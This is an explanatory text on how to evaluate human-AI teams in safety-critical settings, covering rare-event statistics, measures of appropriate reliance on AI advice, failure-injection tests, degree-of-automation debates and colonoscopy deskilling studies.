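A good system can fail a non-inferiority trial when the outcome is rare. MASAI had 175 interval cancers in over 100,000 women. If the AI had truly made no difference, a trial with that many cancers would have passed the 20% margin only about 22% of the time. Failing such a trial means that the evaluators don't know whether the system is safe enough, not that it is dangerous.

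### When no accidents happen

An evaluator who sees no accidents may be tempted to conclude that the system is safe. The calculation is simple. If the chance of an accident in each trial is p, the chance of none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 accident-free trials. In a simulator that runs 45-minute scenarios for 2,000 hours a year, this would take more than 11 years. If one accident occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

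Comparing two conditions takes even longer. Suppose the unaided accident rate is 1 in 10,000 and the AI doubles it. Evaluators would need about 235,000 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose some operators always make a certain fatal error in a given situation and others never do. If 20 operators each face that situation 1,500 times without an accident, the evaluators have 30,000 accident-free trials but have learned about only 20 people. Up to 14% of all operators could still make the error.

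### Near-misses and simulated hazards

Because accidents are rare, evaluators usually count more common events that tend to precede them, such as losses of separation in air traffic control or hard braking in driving. If these events are 100 times as common as accidents, evaluators can learn something useful from a trial in weeks.

Near-misses can stand in for accidents only if evaluators have shown three things:

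- Near-misses and accidents arise in the same way. Two aircraft that pass too closely because of a misheard altitude could have collided for the same reason.
- Sites, crews or periods with more near-misses also have more accidents.
- The AI doesn't change the share of near-misses that become accidents.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an unaided operation has 300 near-misses a year and 1 in 100 becomes an accident, which gives 3 accidents. With the AI, near-misses fall to 150, but controllers react to them more slowly and 1 in 40 becomes an accident, which gives 3.75. A trial that counted only near-misses would make the operation look twice as safe, even though accidents rose by 25%.

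An AI can also change what a measurement means. Automatic emergency braking brakes hard to prevent a crash, so counting hard braking as a sign of danger would make the system look worse when it works as intended. The distance or time left before impact would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on whether the driver or the system braked.

In service, the accident rate from a given hazard is how often the hazard occurs multiplied by the chance that the team fails to deal with it. Records can supply the first number, and simulator runs can supply the second. If a radio failure happens once in 1,000 flights and crews without the AI mishandle 5 of 100 simulated failures, the estimated rate is 1 in 20,000 flights. If crews with the AI mishandle 2 of 100, it is 1 in 50,000. With only 100 runs in each condition, though, chance could easily produce that difference.

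Before relying on such an estimate, evaluators should check that crews in the simulator respond roughly as real crews did in recorded incidents of the same type, and take about as long to notice the problem. Crews in a simulator tend to be alert because they expect trouble, so some sessions should contain no hazard. The hazards should also include faults in the AI, which unaided crews never had to handle. Evaluators also need to know whether the AI changes how often a hazard arises. A tool that helps crews handle fuel emergencies could still increase fuel accidents if its routes leave aircraft with smaller reserves.

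## Measuring when people accept or reject the AI's advice

A trial can measure a team's gain precisely without showing how to improve it. In the planning example, the staff scored 70 alone, the AI scored 80 and the staff with the AI scored 78. The team may have scored lower than the AI because the staff ignored good advice, or because they followed bad advice when their own answers were right. To find out which, evaluators need to record the operator's first answer, the AI's advice and the operator's final answer in every case.

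### Sorting cases by who was right

Evaluators can then sort the 100 cases by whether the first answer and the advice were right.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right in the end | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | Kept the shared answer |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 | Took the right advice 12 times, rejected it 8 times |
| Only the operator | 10 | 6 | Kept the right answer 6 times, gave it up 4 times |
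| Neither | 10 | 0 | Stayed wrong |
| Total | 100 | 78 | |

The two gains come from the middle rows:

- Gain over the human = 12 errors corrected − 4 right answers given up = 8
- Gain over the AI = 6 AI errors avoided − 8 pieces of right advice rejected = −2

An operator who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 90, because neither was right in the last ten cases.

To beat the AI, the team must score more than 80. If the operator still keeps 6 of their 10 right answers, the score is 66 plus the number of times they accept the AI's right advice, so they must accept it more than 14 times out of 20. If they still accept it only 12 times, they must keep more than 8 of their own 10 right answers.

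Operators with the same score can have quite different habits:

| Operator | Right advice accepted, of 20 | Right answers kept, of 10 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 78 |
| B | 18 | 0 | 78 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 78 |

Operator B follows nearly all the advice and needs help noticing the AI's mistakes. Operator C never gives up a right answer but rejects most of the advice that would have improved their answers. A manager who saw only the three scores might give both the same training.

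Only 30 of the 100 cases provide evidence about these habits, so the rates are imprecise. Keeping 6 right answers out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. To compare individual operators, evaluators need many more disagreements than an ordinary trial produces.

A course of action contains several decisions, such as which patrol to thin out and which tanker to send, and a crew may accept some and change others. Evaluators can classify each decision separately. They should also count final answers that match neither the crew's first answer nor the AI's advice, because the table would otherwise not show cases where the AI's wrong suggestion led the crew to a better idea.

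### Two rates for reliance

The standard measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They use only the cases where one side was right and the other wrong:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where only the AI was right, the share in which the operator switched to its answer. In the example, this is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where only the operator was right, the share in which they kept their answer. Here it is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%.

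Researchers had often measured how frequently people ended up agreeing with correct advice. In the example, the AI was right 80 times and the operator agreed with it in 72 of those cases, or 90%. That figure overstates how well the operator used the AI, because in 60 of the 72 cases the operator had already given the right answer.

According to Schemmer and colleagues, if nothing changes in the cases where the operator and the AI agree, the team beats the AI only when the operator keeps a right answer against wrong advice more times than they reject right advice. In the example, the operator keeps 6 right answers but rejects right advice 8 times, so the team does worse than the AI. You can't tell this from the rates alone, because the result also depends on how many cases of each kind there are.

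The names for these outcomes vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, includes one scheme in which an operator's switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" and another in which it is "beneficial over-reliance". Reporting the counts for all four rows avoids the confusion.

Both rates, like a simple count of right answers, give all errors equal weight, so evaluators still need to weight them by severity.

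### Comparing the operator with an ideal chooser

Nobody could reach 90 in the example without knowing the correct answers in advance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a more realistic benchmark in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both the human's and the AI's answers, knows how often each is right in similar cases, and chooses the one more likely to be right.

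Suppose the 30 disagreements in the example involve two kinds of storm that planners can tell apart.

| Kind of storm | Disagreements | AI right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Partly outside radar coverage | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI on ordinary storms and with the operator on the others, getting 26 of the 30 right and scoring 86 overall. Always following the AI gives 80, so the operator's judgement can add at most 6 points.

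The real operator sided with the AI in 16 disagreements, 12 times correctly and 4 times wrongly. An ideal decision-maker who could side with the AI only 16 times would use all 16 on ordinary storms and score 60 + (16 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.1) + 8 = 82.8 on average. That figure divides the operator's shortfall into two parts:

- *Reliance loss*, from following the AI too rarely or too often: 86 − 82.8 = 3.2 points
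- *Discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases: 82.8 − 78 = 4.8 points

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 6 points that judgement could add, which gives 53% and 80%. These add up to more than 100% because the team did worse than the AI alone.

This operator follows the AI less often than the ideal decision-maker, but telling them to trust it more would help very little unless they also learned when to trust it. Of the 14 pieces of advice they rejected, 8 were right and 6 would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Accepting four of the 14 at random would therefore raise the score by only about half a point. Telling them that the AI does badly on storms partly outside radar coverage could raise it by up to 8 points.

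The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If evaluators put each storm in its own group, the ideal decision-maker always knows who was right and scores 90. Grouping the storms too broadly hides patterns that a good planner would use. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating each case as its own group, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on held-out data. In a trial with a few hundred cases, defining a small number of groups before seeing any results is safer.

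Guo and colleagues applied the method to other researchers' experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not clearly improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people follow the AI too often. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it slightly too often, but that this reduced their accuracy only a little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

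In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by using their answers along with the AI's. Evaluators should check whether operators' judgments can add anything to the AI's before they blame operators for failing to beat it.

The method assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a controller who hears "turn 20 degrees" and decides on 15. Discrimination loss also doesn't separate two mistakes, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself. And the ideal decision-maker can only use information that the evaluators recorded. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) shows how to calculate how much the best achievable score would rise if decisions also took another source of information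 into account. An air traffic organisation could use this to find out whether pilots' reports of turbulence contain anything that the AI's advice leaves out.

### How asking for a first answer changes the task

All these measures require the operator's answer without the AI, and asking for it first may change how the operator responds to the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up, and that thinking alone first may make them less likely to accept bad advice. The rate they measure for accepting correct advice could therefore be too low, and the rate for keeping correct answers too high.

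In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's advice with the question, while others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This means they followed the AI closer to the right number of times but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

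Evaluators should therefore measure the joint score with the AI working as it would in service, and ask for first answers in a separate set of runs. If the two sets have similar joint scores, the sorted cases probably explain the result well. If the scores differ a lot, asking for a first answer has changed the work, and may be worth adopting or avoiding for that reason. Alternatively, Schemmer and colleagues suggest using a statistical model to predict the first answer from cases people solved without the AI. This doesn't change the task, but the model would be wrong about some operators on some cases.

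### Radiologists who were given AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 radiologists used an AI that estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. The radiologists read past cases from the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had no access to the history. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

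The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance, while the clinical history did. The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account and moved their own estimates towards them. This improved their performance when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Likewise, the predictions helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were confident.

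More information can't harm someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with what they had seen themselves. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own observations.

Treating the prediction as independent is the more harmful error. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and the X-ray shows a shadow four times as common in people who have it. The shadow raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a 50% chance. The AI also reports 50%, based on the same shadow and nothing else, so its report adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 50%. If they treat the report as fresh evidence, they multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 80%. If they also give it only half the weight of fresh evidence, they multiply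 by two and arrive at 67%, which is still too high.

Agarwal and colleagues show that someone whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still benefit from it. The AI's predictions can do harm when people double count the evidence they share with it. Radiologists and sector teams are both at risk of this because their AI often reads the same image or radar picture as they do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the choice of system should depend on how useful the AI's information is when combined with the person's, which a benchmark score for the AI alone doesn't measure.

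The participants' work resembled ordinary remote radiology, but no patient's care depended on their answers, and the experiment did not show what happens after months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides some field evidence. It used data on nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans from a hospital system that introduced an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the scans the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

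The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are wrong. A radiologist who rejects 12 must accept at least 3 wrong flags, and would accept all 15 if every rejection were a mistake. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patient mortality, which is reassuring, but deaths are too rare and have too many causes to reveal a modest rise in misdiagnoses. They also found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted almost all of them. A hospital could have a second reader check a random sample of both accepted and rejected flags to find out which habit is safer.

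### Physicians who were given a language model

Goh and colleagues (2024) ran an early randomised trial with a chatbot, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. Half used only their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

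The trial can't show whether the physicians rejected good advice. The researchers wrote the prompt for the AI-alone condition, whereas the physicians typed their own questions and may have received worse answers. To sort cases by who was right, evaluators must save the advice that each operator saw. Otherwise they will attribute errors caused by poorly worded questions to poor decisions about whether to accept the advice.

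A second trial by the same group had partly different results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, which often has more than one acceptable answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but the interval for that comparison ran from 9 points worse to 7 points better, so it is unclear whether physicians improved on GPT-4's own performance. Much stronger models have since replaced the GPT-4 model used in both trials, so the scores for the AI alone are out of date.

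### What improves reliance

**Explanations.** Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Each person gave a first answer and then saw the AI's advice, either alone or with highlights on the words that influenced it.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept their own right answer | 71.9% | 69.5% |
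| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting led people to accept more correct advice (p = 0.05) and did not clearly affect how often they kept their correct answers. But they still rejected most of the correct advice they needed.

The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, although its normal accuracy was 86%. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but it makes the accuracy figures a poor guide to ordinary use. If people with explanations used the AI at its normal accuracy and kept the same habits of accepting and rejecting its advice, they would score about 68%, far below the AI's 86%. This estimate assumes that they would be right 55% of the time alone and that their errors would be unrelated to the AI's.

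Later experiments also produced discouraging results on wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, so the explanations didn't help them detect the AI's mistakes.

Some explanations raise one rate but lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several kinds. People who saw similar past examples accepted more right advice than people who saw which features had influenced the AI, but they kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. Whether this helps the team depends on how often only the AI is right and how often only the operator is. Suppose examples raise acceptance of right advice from 60%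 to 75% and lower the share of right answers kept from 60% to 40%. In the planning example, the team's score would rise from 78 to 79. If only the operator were right in 20 cases and only the AI in 10, the same change would lower the score by 2.5 points.

**Stated confidence.** The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still did no better on average, so showing probabilities isn't enough on its own. But in an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people who saw the AI's probabilities were significantly more accurate than people who worked without the AI. The probabilities were *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the statements the AI rated 80% likely to be true were true. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact numbers and could suit a controller with little time to read.

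When the AI was confident, however, people did worse than if they had followed it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, whereas the radiologists had given too little weight to the AI. The two groups may therefore need different remedies, because a display that proves the AI's accuracy will do little for people who overrate their own judgement.

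Tutorials that reveal people's errors can correct their view of their own ability, but this doesn't automatically lead them to accept the right advice. Training should probably concentrate on past cases in which operators and the AI gave different answers. Operators could work through these cases, learn the outcome of each, and then face new ones to show whether they have learned a pattern or just memorised examples. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own information correctly, it would make sense to give them the AI's help with many more patients. Their experiment didn't test whether training can teach radiologists to do this.

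**Assigning cases.** An organisation can also give each case to either the person or the AI, so that nobody has to combine their answers. In the storm example, sending ordinary storms to the AI and the rest to the planners would score 86, the same as the ideal decision-maker.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement for the X-rays would assign most patients to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the remaining statements to people along with its estimate. Showing them the estimate added almost nothing, because an uncertain estimate contains little information. The researchers predicted the accuracy of five policies from an initial round and then tested all five on people. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. This makes the remedy the best-tested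 of the four, though only on a task that needs no expertise.

The right division of statements between people and AI also changes as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the researchers recalculated the policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, people still received a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before. The combination was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

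In radiology, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol have argued for a clear separation of roles in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). This is a problem in safety-critical work because nobody checks the cases assigned to the AI. If the AI is confidently wrong about a rare emergency, assignment by confidence sends that emergency to the AI. Evaluators should test the assignment rule on off-nominal events, and the organisation should have people review a random sample of the AI's decisions. Where the law requires a person to make every decision, cases can't be assigned fully to the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, the best remaining policy was to show people the AI's estimate every time.

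### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

Asking operators how much they trust an AI takes much less work than recording three answers per case. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice (0.425 squared).

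Even if trust correlated perfectly with how often people follow advice, it wouldn't show whether they follow the right advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people with more trust accepted more correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. A training course that raised trust could therefore make a team better or worse. Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. The highlighted words led people to accept more correct advice, but average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.4 with them and 4.45 without.

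Professionals' reports can also make them seem less reliant on an AI than they are. Kraft and colleagues cite research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about an AI's advice but relied on it anyway. A hospital that surveyed such clinicians might conclude that over-reliance was not a danger and not test how they respond to wrong advice. Questionnaires are more useful after the cases have been sorted. If the counts show that one controller rejects nearly all correct advice, asking them about trust may reveal that the AI once gave them a dangerous instruction.

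## Testing AI failure, rare emergencies and loss of skill

An operator who uses the AI's advice well in routine work may still struggle when the AI shuts down or gives a wrong answer that looks right. These failures are rare, so a trial of routine work can show a gain in performance without revealing a larger loss when the AI fails.

Suppose a sector team without an AI mishandles 10 of every 1,000 conflicts between aircraft. With the AI working, the team mishandles 4. When the AI fails, the controllers take over traffic they haven't been following closely, and they mishandle 300 of every 1,000. Whether the AI makes the sector safer then depends on how often it fails.

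| Conflicts in which the AI fails | Errors while it works | Errors when it fails | Total errors per 1,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 50 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 18.8 |

The team does better with the AI as long as the AI fails in fewer than about 20 of every 1,000 conflicts. A trial in which the AI never failed would show a 60% reduction in errors in all three cases. Evaluators can use AI-alone runs and service records to estimate how often the AI fails, but they have to make it fail to find out how people cope.

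### Making the AI fail

A failure test needs operators who have grown used to the AI and others who have never had it:

1. Evaluators randomly divide similar operators into two groups, one with the AI and one without. Both practise in the simulator until their scores level off.
2. The first group works with the AI for several sessions, until people rely on it as they would in service.
3. In one session, the evaluators inject a fault or withdraw the AI without warning. The other group gets the same traffic at the same point in its own session.
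4. The evaluators record how long operators take to notice the problem, how long they take to recover, and the outcome, such as losses of separation.

The time to notice a failure starts when the first sign of trouble appears on the operator's screen. Suppose the AI's traffic picture freezes at 10:00, the controller notices at 10:04, and the traffic is back within limits at 10:09. Noticing took four minutes and recovery took five. Operators who never notice stay in the results as failures.

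The choice of fault determines what the test measures.

| Fault | What operators with the AI see | What operators without it face |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shuts down | A blank panel or an alarm | The same traffic, with no interruption |
| The AI misses a hazard | Nothing unusual | The same hazard, which they must find themselves |
| The AI proposes an unsafe plan | A plan in the usual format | The same problem, with no plan |
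| The AI uses old data | A plan that was right ten minutes ago | The same problem, with current data |

A shutdown mainly tests recovery, because everyone can see it. The other three are silent errors, which also test whether anyone notices. A crew could handle every shutdown well and still send aircraft into closed airspace because the AI's plan looked normal. A test of silent errors is fair only if operators have some way to detect them, such as a weather display that conflicts with the AI's route.

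Faults also have to be rare. Once operators have seen one, they watch the AI more closely, so evaluators can test each operator's response to an unexpected fault only once. If 10% of operators without the AI and 40% of those with it mishandle the event, evaluators need about 32 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations can spare 64 controllers at once, but they could add one fault to each controller's regular simulator training over a year. Operators should know that any session may contain a fault, but not which session or what kind.

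Later faults are still useful because they show how people perform once they know the AI can fail. Evaluators could show a few failures during training to a randomly chosen group of operators, then check whether that group handles the next failure better than the others.

Finally, an announced session without the AI can help explain a poor result. Suppose 90% of operators who never had the AI handle an emergency well, compared with 70% of those who lose it without warning. If the second group reaches 88% when told in advance that they will work without it, they still have nearly all their skill. They did badly because they had lost track of the traffic, so a better display might help them more than extra practice.

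### Measuring awareness and workload

*Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. To measure it, evaluators can freeze the simulation at an unexpected moment, hide the displays and ask the operator questions such as "Which aircraft are climbing?" and "Which two will pass closest in the next five minutes?" They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT.

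Freezing the simulation just before a fault would make operators more alert to it. Evaluators can avoid this by freezing the simulation for one group of operators at the point where another group meets the fault. They can then compare the first group's awareness with the second group's recovery, but they can't link awareness to recovery for individual operators.

*Workload* is how hard the task is for the person doing it. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The simplest score is the average of the six ratings. If an operator's ratings are 70, 10, 80, 65, 35 and 40 out of 100, the average is a moderate 50, even though time pressure was severe at 80. Evaluators should therefore report the separate ratings as well as the average.

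Neither measure can replace a measure of performance. Lower workload may mean that a controller has more time for difficult aircraft or has stopped watching. The effect of automation on workload also varies. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies of partly automated driving found a poor level of workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

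Awareness and workload are most useful for explaining why a team recovered badly.

| Result of the failure test | Other measurements | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed late | Low awareness, low workload | People had stopped monitoring | Give them a more active part in decisions |
| Noticed late | Low awareness, high workload | People had no time to monitor | Reduce traffic or add staff |
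| Noticed early, recovered slowly | Good awareness, high workload | Too much to do at takeover | Simplify the handover |
| Noticed early, chose the wrong action | Good awareness, moderate workload | Lost or missing skill | Practise without the AI |

### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

An AI that highlights a conflict leaves the controller to decide what to do. One that chooses which aircraft to turn does more of the work, and one that also sends the instruction does even more. Researchers call how much of the work the AI does the *degree of automation*, or DOA. Many of them expect a higher DOA to improve routine work but make failures harder to handle.

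In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which covered 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the measured quantity rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

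| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is the clearest result. The evidence on breakdowns is weaker, since only five of the nine experiments found worse performance with more automation. The method uses ranks, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in seconds or errors. The measure of performance after a breakdown covers only complete breakdowns, in which people had to do the task by hand. The researchers counted failures to catch silent errors as signs of poor situation awareness, so part of the apparent loss of awareness is a loss of performance.

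The correlation was much stronger, −0.90, among experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, but only two of those experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both share authors with the meta-analysis. The result has become a popular argument for leaving the choice of action to people. That advice is plausible, because someone who chooses actions has to keep up with the situation, but two experiments are weak evidence for a design rule.

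Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in the task. Partly for this reason, Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator. They already had doubts about the effect in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), which lists a series of simulator studies that began in 1997, many of them at the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme.

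In the 2020 study, operators tested a nuclear plant's pressure-relief system by hand or with one of three levels of help from computerised procedures. Each condition had eight crews, according to Wickens and colleagues. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not perform significantly worse, and they had better situation awareness on the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

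Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not test a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant failed while the computerised procedures kept working, and a working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also object that the study did not measure routine performance and that its awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased.

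The small sample is another weakness. An experiment that compares eight crews with themselves can reliably detect only a difference larger than one standard deviation of the crews' individual differences, so it could easily miss a moderate loss.

Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear study did not test an automation failure. But they accept that the meta-analysis had little evidence from real operators in complex work, and say the question remains open for such work. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so results from simple tasks can't predict performance in a control room. Better experiments might not resolve this objection, and if it is correct, an organisation has even more reason to test its own system.

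The dispute has continued, and since 2024 it has partly been about what should count as an automation failure. In practice, evaluators can separate failures of the AI from failures of the system it helps to control.

| | The AI works | The AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Routine gain | Whether people notice and take over |
| Emergency in the plant or airspace | Whether the AI helps in an emergency | Whether people can manage the emergency without it |

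The 2014 meta-analysis compared the two cells in the top row, while the nuclear study tested the bottom left. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., also tested the bottom left and found that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted operation. The bottom-right cell is the most dangerous, and it may be more common than it looks because an AI is most likely to be wrong about unusual events. For example, a reactor crew could face a leaking valve while using an AI that was not trained on that pattern of readings. Trials leave out this case if they never combine an emergency with an AI fault.

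### Colonoscopy before and after routine AI use

A failure test can show that operators lose track of the situation within minutes. Over months, they may also lose some of their skill at doing the work without help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Performance is usually measured as the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

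In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

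| Period and condition | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell at all four centres, by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI.

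The study wasn't randomised, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose about 74%, from 795 to 1,382, over a similar period. Doctors with more patients may have examined each one more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

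The patients also changed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, which would lower detection. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, and couldn't account for unrecorded differences. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, as would happen if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance.

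Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that the AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation, and its search found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063). The result is a good reason to measure unaided skill, but it doesn't show how much skill these doctors lost because of the AI.

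A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

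| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed clearly from its starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a substantial loss remains possible. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. Because the phases always came in the same order, ordinary learning over many months could have hidden a loss.

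The trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a brief outage, and the Norwegian result to a service that stops using its AI permanently.

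Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began using an AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates learned faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, so it is unclear whether they would have improved more without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials to find out.

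### Why the date of a baseline matters

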